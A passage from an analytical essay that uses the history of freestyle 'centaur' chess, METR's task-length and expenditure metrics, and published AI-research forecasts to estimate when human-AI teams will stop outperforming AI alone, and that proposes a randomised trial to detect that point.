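Oversight belongs in the table only if it reduces the risk. A reviewer who approves changes without reading them gives the company someone to hold responsible, but doesn't make an accident less likely. About half of all pull requests at He and colleagues' company were approved without comment, both before the AI surge and after it. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully, but the company's records don't show which ones did.

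## What chess can say about the date

Well-known commentators have drawn opposite lessons from centaur chess, and they disagree about how long the centaurs' advantage lasted. Tyler Cowen brought freestyle chess to a wide audience in his 2013 book *Average Is Over*, which treats it as a model for future work. The Daily Beast's *Welcome to Tyler Cowen's Future of Genius Machines* explains that, in Cowen's view, the people who prosper will be those who know which program to consult and when to overrule it. In an interview reproduced by Farnam Street, Cowen said that a practised human with a computer would mostly beat a computer alone.

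But Cowen always expected the advantage of human-computer teams to end. The book describes four stages. At first the machine adds hardly anything, then experts fill the gaps in what it can do, then people who understand the program need only a little knowledge of the field, and finally "the humans aren't needed much at all". In November 2013, *What are humans still good for?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, reported that some players thought people no longer added anything at 90 minutes a game, though they still did at a day per move. The post also gave the hypothetical example of someone who helps a program read medical scans, adds real value for thirteen years and then suddenly adds none. The blog declared the centaur finished in 2017, which reversed Cowen's claim about the present but was consistent with his forecast.

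Gwern was much harsher. In the 2018 comment that avturchin reposted, he called it irresponsible to encourage complacency when nothing was stopping chess engines from improving. He gave human-computer teams barely a decade of advantage in chess and a year at best in go. He thought a top go player in 2016 might still have spotted the kind of delusion that made AlphaGo lose a game to Lee Sedol, but that by 2017 a human partner would have been a liability. He cited no games between a team and the program alone. Avturchin, not Gwern, worded the post's title, which extends a ten-year limit to every field.

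New Savanna (2022) objected to Cowen's book much as the reader who answered Gwern had, arguing that most working environments, unlike chess, are ill-defined. If that is right, it counts equally against Cowen's optimism and Gwern's pessimism.

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells AI for programming, applied the comparison to software in Douthat's *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.*, an episode of a New York Times podcast. He said software was already in its centaur phase, which might be "very brief", although demand for engineers could rise while it lasted. Infobae's *La "fase centauro"* (2026) reports that he put the same phase in chess at 15 or 20 years. Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'* gives a date instead of a duration, with teams on top "15 to 20 years ago". Either way, Amodei bases "very brief" on his view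 that AI is now improving much faster, not on chess, where a phase of 15 or 20 years would suggest a long wait.

### Counting years

The simplest forecast would take the length of the centaur period in chess and add it to the date when AI catches up with human researchers. The length depends almost entirely on which events one picks:

| Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 2005, first PAL/CSS tournament | 2008, last PAL/CSS tournament | 3 |
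| 1997, Deep Blue beats Kasparov | 2008, last PAL/CSS tournament | 11 |
| 2005, first PAL/CSS tournament | 2017, no measurable edge | 12 |
| 1997, Deep Blue beats Kasparov | 2017, no measurable edge | 20 |

The shorter periods are the least defensible. The tournaments stopped in 2008, but the centaurs' advantage probably continued, and 2005 is only when regular measurement began. Counting from Deep Blue's victory in 1997 to the most likely end of the advantage, between 2014 and 2017, gives 17 to 20 years, which is closer to Amodei's figure than to Gwern's. But 1997 is also a debatable start, since Deep Blue was a special-purpose machine that won one match.

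Settling these dates would not make the method much better. Gwern thought the chess period would have been shorter if more people had seriously researched engines. If so, its length partly reflects how hard people were working on chess programs, which has nothing to do with how hard companies are working to build AI researchers. In go, where DeepMind made very rapid progress, the period lasted two years at most. A forecaster who used both games would have to predict a centaur period in research of anywhere from one to twenty years.

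### Measuring the gap in skill

A better approach might be to measure how far ahead the engine was when its human partner stopped being useful. In spring 2014, when the team's edge was about 30 Elo points, Komodo was rated 3131 on the TCEC list and close to 3300 on several others. Magnus Carlsen, the world champion, was rated about 2880 on the human list. The gap was therefore between roughly 250 and 420 points, which gave the champion an expected score of between 8 and 19 per cent against the engine. By 2017, when the edge was too small to measure, the gap was probably wider.

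This range is only a rough guess, because engines and people earned those ratings against different opponents. It is also based on champions, but the two amateurs of ZackS were far weaker than any champion and still contributed opening preparation and knowledge of their engines. So even in chess there is no single gap in playing strength at which the human partner becomes useless.

Research has no unit for measuring such a gap. Researchers don't play each other, but judges could compare pairs of anonymous papers on the same question, which would give something like an Elo rating. If judges preferred the AI's paper 64 per cent of the time, the AI would be 100 points ahead. That number would average over very different skills. An AI that was far better than people at running experiments but somewhat worse at choosing them could be well ahead overall and still need a human partner.

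Money is the most promising substitute. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI is the better buy only on smaller budgets. METR tried the metric on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors needed roughly 16 hours for each one per cent gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models each started from a highly optimised record and could spend up to $10,000 a run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

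Measuring in dollars at least allows a comparison across tasks, and METR's figure includes the cost of experiments. But METR calls its estimate of human costs very uncertain, the contest is a single task with an automatic score, and no human-AI team took part. Even a precise expenditure horizon would show only when AI becomes the stronger partner, not how much longer a person remains useful after that.

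### Following the human contribution

A forecaster could track how often human help improves a result instead of comparing strengths. Counting interventions is not enough, because people may keep intervening out of habit. The forecaster would have to withhold help at random and compare the outcomes.

Suppose that with one generation of AI, projects succeed 70 per cent of the time when the researcher steps in and 50 per cent when the researcher has to hold back. With the next generation the figures are 78 and 70, and with the one after that, 84 and 85. The benefit of stepping in falls from 20 percentage points to 8 and then to −1, and this could happen even if researchers wanted to step in equally often throughout. Because success rates rise with every generation, the laboratory might not notice that stepping in no longer helps.

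Nobody kept such records in freestyle chess, but the team edge provides a rough test of the method. The edge was about 100 Elo points in 2007 and 30 in 2014. Extending a straight line through those two figures would have predicted an edge of zero in 2017, which is what the Ultimate Challenge appeared to show.

This success owes a lot to luck. The 2014 results are compatible with a true edge of 10 points, which would make the line reach zero in early 2015, and with one of 50, which would delay that until 2021. The straight line also matters, because if the edge shrinks by the same proportion each year instead of the same number of points, it would still have been about 18 points in 2017 and would never reach zero. The 2017 tournament could probably have revealed an edge of 30 points, but not one of 18. Still, this method tracks the quantity the forecast is about, and more data would reduce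 its errors, while better records would not reduce the errors of a count of years.

### Task length as a clock

Forecasts of AI progress often use METR's time horizon, which measures AI by the length of the tasks it can do. METR has skilled people carry out a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the probability that a model completes a task that takes a person t hours is

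p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a person takes, so a model with a 12-hour horizon fails half the tasks that take a person 12 hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works. If b is 1, this model succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time only on tasks that take a person 3 hours or less.

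Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 one of about 12 hours in February 2026. METR first estimated in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent progress has been faster, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

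The time horizon can replace the calendar in an illustration. Let parity be the point at which AI alone does as well as a human alone on some kind of research, and suppose that people remain useful until the AI's horizon is m times what it was at parity. If the horizon doubles every d months, the team edge lasts for

d × log₂(m) months

| Growth in task length after parity | Doublings | Months, if each doubling takes 4 | Months, if each doubling takes 7 |
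|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 3 | 12 | 21 |
| 64-fold | 6 | 24 | 42 |

The multiples of 8 and 64 are invented. No study provides a real one, and chess can't either. At 30 to 50 Elo points per doubling of engine speed, the 2014 gap of 250 to 420 points corresponds to anywhere from 5 to 14 doublings, and nobody knows how many doublings of task length in research would match one doubling of speed in chess.

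The table also treats every doubling as an equal step, which doesn't fit the data. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people two minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that two-to-thirty-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. The table's assumption may be reasonable for longer tasks, but a doubling time estimated partly from tasks within the range could be misleading.

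The doubling time is also unlikely to stay constant if AI helps to build its successors. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before, six doublings take about 15 months instead of 24.

The horizon is now hard to measure. METR's 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little to mark its upper limit. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed only a small and unrepresentative group of people. He also points out that a computer scores every task, that few tasks punish mistakes and that none requires working with anyone else. A human partner has least to offer under these conditions.

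METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results, and Newsroom America describes two of them: METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Progress on real work may be slower too. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such extrapolations with OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, and researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so the figures could reflect changes in what they assign. But if progress is slower on real research than on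 METR's tasks, the numbers of months in the table are too low.

### Forecasts of automated research

The illustration gives a duration, so estimating when the team edge will end also requires a date for parity. Published forecasts of automated research concern several different events, so they don't readily provide that date.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" that could take over AI research, and a later system that could automate all white-collar work. In November 2026, all its forecasters thought the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of the later system arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi quotes these figures and disagrees slightly, putting the chance of a superhuman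 AI researcher in 2027 below one half.

These forecasts change a lot. In February 2026 the group concluded that progress was about two-thirds as fast as in its scenario and put human-level AI between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, later moved his median for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027. That three-year shift, made within months, is as large as most of the durations in the table above.

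The main cause was a METR report of 5 November on Anthropic's internal research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the measure covers tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

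The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people remained in control and used AI mostly as an assistant, so human-AI teams achieved the doubling. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role, but we can't tell from a company's overall pace what its AI would have achieved without the staff.

OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its target of a model that can advance research on deep learning and alignment by March 2028. It could meet this target even if people still improved the model's results, or miss it because the model was unreliable in ways that had little to do with human partners.

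None of these is a forecast of when human-AI teams will stop outperforming AI alone. In chess, engines were already stronger than nearly everyone in 2005, yet good teams kept an edge over them for years. A superhuman AI researcher might also do better with a person's help. If so, the AI Futures date is closer to the start of the period in the illustration than to its end. If parity came in mid-2027, the team edge would end between mid-2028 and early 2031, according to the table. But an AI that is already superhuman has passed parity, so some of that time would have gone by when it arrived. If it could improve itself quickly, the rest might pass in weeks.

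### A trial that would detect the end

A well-designed trial could replace much of this guesswork. It would give each of a set of unanswered research questions to three groups: researchers without AI, AI without researchers, and researchers with AI. Each group would have the same deadline and the same budget to cover wages, AI and experiments. With $3,000 per question and researchers paid $150 an hour, the researchers without AI could work for 20 hours if they ran no paid experiments. The team with both might buy 8 hours of a researcher's time and spend the remaining $1,800 on computing. The AI group would spend its whole budget on computing.

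Giving both sides the same budget rules out better hardware as the reason one side wins, which nobody managed to do in freestyle chess. But the result could depend on the size of the budget, since METR found that AI does relatively well on small budgets. The organisers should therefore run the trial with both a small and a large budget.

The researchers would also need time to practise with the AI before the trial began. Freestyle players spent years learning where their engines went wrong, and testing researchers new to the AI could lead to the conclusion that teams had lost their advantage before they really had.

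Graders should not know which group produced which answer. Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers they graded, and might have recognised the style even if nobody had told them. An editor could put all the reports into one format before the graders see them. Someone should also rerun the most important experiments, because otherwise a team might win with a more convincing account of a wrong result.

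The number of questions determines how small an edge the trial can find. Suppose the team's true advantage over the AI is a fifth of the standard deviation of the difference between their scores on a question. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, the trial needs about

n = (2.8 / 0.2)² ≈ 200 questions.

At $3,000 for each group, this would cost about $1.8 million before grading. With 200 questions, a measured edge of zero would rule out a true edge of more than about 0.14 standard deviations. No trial can prove that the edge is exactly zero, so the organisers should decide beforehand how small an edge they would treat as none. Once the AI clearly outperforms researchers working without it, the organisers could drop that group and spend the money on more questions.

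The organisers would have to repeat the trial with each generation of AI, using new questions because the old answers might have entered the training data. The new questions might be harder or suit people better, so the organisers could also test the previous generation on some of them, with and without researchers, just as a few shared opponents make two lists of chess ratings comparable.

Speed would be the main difficulty. If the trial and its grading take six months and the time horizon doubles every four months, the best AI at the end will have a horizon nearly three times as long as the one in the trial. A small but real team advantage at the start could disappear before the results were published. A company could get results faster by randomly withholding help during its everyday research, but only the company would see them unless it published.
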